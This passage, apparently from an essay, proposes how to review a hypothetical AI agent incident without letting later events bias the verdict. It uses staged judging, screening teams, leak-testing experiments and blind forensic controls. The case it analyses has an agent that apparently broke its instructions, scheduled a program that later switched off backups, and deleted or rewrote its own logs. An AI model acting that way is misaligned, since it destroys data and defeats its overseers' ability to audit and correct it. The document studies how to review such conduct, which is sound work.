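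The proof imagines a huge table of random zeros and ones, with 2^m rows and m columns. Someone claims that at least one row contains only zeros, and the secret is which row it is. Anyone can look up any entry, but has to name the row to do so. A given row is all zeros with probability 2^−m, so the chance that the table has no such row is

(1 − 2^−m)^(2^m) ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%

Suppose a method could prove the claim while keeping the row secret. When the claim was false, a cheat could pick a row at random, pretend it was all zeros, and otherwise follow the method exactly. The checker could detect this only by looking up an entry in that row. So a checker that reliably catches cheats must also look in the right row when the claim is true. It can then find the secret by testing each row it has looked at.

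The result extends to debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge. If both systems know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it. If only the honest one knows it, the judge or the opponent can still discover it.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every claim, but particular claims may still be provable in secret. Chiesa and colleagues also found a general way round it, in which the oracle signs each answer. The company can then prove that it holds genuine signed answers supporting its claim, and the checker doesn't have to look anything up. Everyone must trust the signer, who sees the questions, to sign only honest answers. In the March case, the signer would be a person who had read the first week's logs and judged what the agent knew. Cryptography could hide the logs from everyone else, but it couldn't ensure that the signer hadn't heard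 about the third week.

### A design for the March case

Ordinary procedures could give a review of the March incident most of the benefit of excluding out-of-scope information. Before the review starts, the company gives an outside body a digital fingerprint of every log from March, so that nobody can later replace or remove a file unnoticed. The company and the reviewers also agree in writing that the question is whether the agent knowingly broke its instructions between 1 and 7 March.

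A screening team then reads everything. It should not include the company's lawyers, and it has no say in the verdict. As far as possible, it selects records by date alone, because people who know about the deletions might otherwise pick the entries from the first week that look most sinister. It also removes traces of later events, such as an engineer's comment from 20 March or a folder named "second incident". It records each removal and the reason for it, so that a neutral person can settle any dispute about the selection.

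A separate judging team receives the screened file in stages and must commit to a written finding at each one.

| Stage | What the judging team receives | What it records before continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's instructions | What they forbade |
| 2 | Commands and results from 1–7 March | Which commands broke the instructions |
| 3 | The chain of thought from the same days | How likely it is that the agent acted knowingly |
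| 4 | The company's explanation | The final verdict, with reasons for any change |
| 5 | The third week's logs, if a later decision requires them | A separate opinion that leaves the verdict as it was |

The order roughly follows the forensic criteria. Commands and their results are more objective than the chain of thought, and less likely to influence how the team interprets everything it reads afterwards. The company's explanation is the least objective, so the team reads it last, just before reaching a verdict.

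The two teams never speak, and send written questions through a clerk who logs every document before passing it on. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated version of this log for AI services, in which a user's data can't leave an enclave until a second enclave has recorded exactly what is leaving, who will receive it, and why. This added about 0.5% to the time an agent took on a set of test tasks. For the March review, a shared register with dated entries would be enough if neither team could alter it.

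The log also makes a Kastigar-style check possible. If someone claims that the third week influenced the verdict, the company would have to show that each finding rests on documents the judging team had received by that stage. This check would not catch a reviewer who had read a news story at home, so reviewers should state what they have heard about the incident before they start and report anything they learn along the way. If a reviewer finds out about the deletions before stage 3, replacing them is better than telling them to disregard what they learned.

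### Testing for leaks

The company can test the screened file on trial reviewers who will take no part in the real case. Chance decides what each one receives. The first group gets the screened file, and the second gets the same file with an account of the third week. If adverse verdicts rise from 50% in the first group to 60% in the second, the deletions clearly matter, and it is worth working hard to keep them out. The number of reviewers needed in each group is

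n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.6, and p is their average, 0.55. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is about 390 per group.

A third group can test a suspected clue. Its members get the screened file with, say, the folder name "second incident" left in. If N, L and E are the rates of adverse verdicts with the screened file, with the clue, and with the full account, then

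share of the effect that leaks = (L − N) / (E − N)

This is the formula for residual influence, with a clue in place of an instruction. If the folder name raised adverse verdicts from 50% to 52%, a fifth of the effect would still be reaching reviewers through the name. Detecting a difference that small would take about 9,800 reviewers per group, which is impractical with people. An AI judge could be run that many times and might identify clues worth removing, though people might notice different ones.

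A less demanding test is to ask trial reviewers to guess whether a case involved later misconduct. Half of them receive screened files from cases that did, and the rest receive similar files from cases that didn't. If the screening works, they should guess right about half the time. About 195 reviewers making one guess each would be enough to detect a success rate of 60%. A success rate clearly above half would show that the files still contained clues about the misconduct, but not that those clues would have changed the verdict.

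The test files must look like real work, since people may be more careful when they know they are being tested. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* describes how a Houston laboratory does this. Its staff book fake evidence into the police property room with genuine barcodes. Analysts could see who had requested each test, so the laboratory asked a police officer to submit the requests. Since 2017, it has used a computer system that can hide from everyone outside the quality division which samples are fake.

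### When exclusion misleads the reviewer

According to *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, some forensic examiners object that knowing the context makes them more accurate. The psychologist Bill Thompson examined this claim with a statistical model in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*. Examiners set a threshold for how similar two prints must be before they declare a match, and incriminating information can lead them to lower it. Thompson fitted his model to data from the most extensive study of fingerprint examiners' accuracy and found that lowering the threshold can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

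His argument applies to information that has no bearing on the examiner's task, but withheld conduct is sometimes necessary to understand the permitted evidence. Suppose that on 5 March the agent scheduled a program called "cleanup", and on 19 March the program switched off the backups. The command belongs to the first week, but a reviewer who sees only the program's name would probably take it for routine maintenance. The screening team should tell the judging team what the program was written to do, even though this reveals some of the agent's plans for later in the month.

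Later conduct can also damage the earlier record. If the agent's deletions in the third week removed ten minutes of entries from 4 March, a reviewer who doesn't know this may assume that nothing happened then. A short note might prevent the mistake: "Some entries from 4 March are missing, and the gap does not mean that the agent was inactive." But if the agent rewrote entries instead of deleting them, the reviewer needs to know what it changed and when. The company should then widen the scope of the review, because no verdict on the first week would be reliable without information about the third. METR's investigators were in a similar position when they learned that agents could have edited the message board after the agreed dates.

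Exclusion is also wrong when the decision is broader than the question the reviewer was asked. A verdict on the first week might settle a customer's claim, but it would be reckless to use that verdict alone to decide whether the agent should keep managing the database. Whoever makes that decision needs both the judging team's verdict and the logs from the third week.
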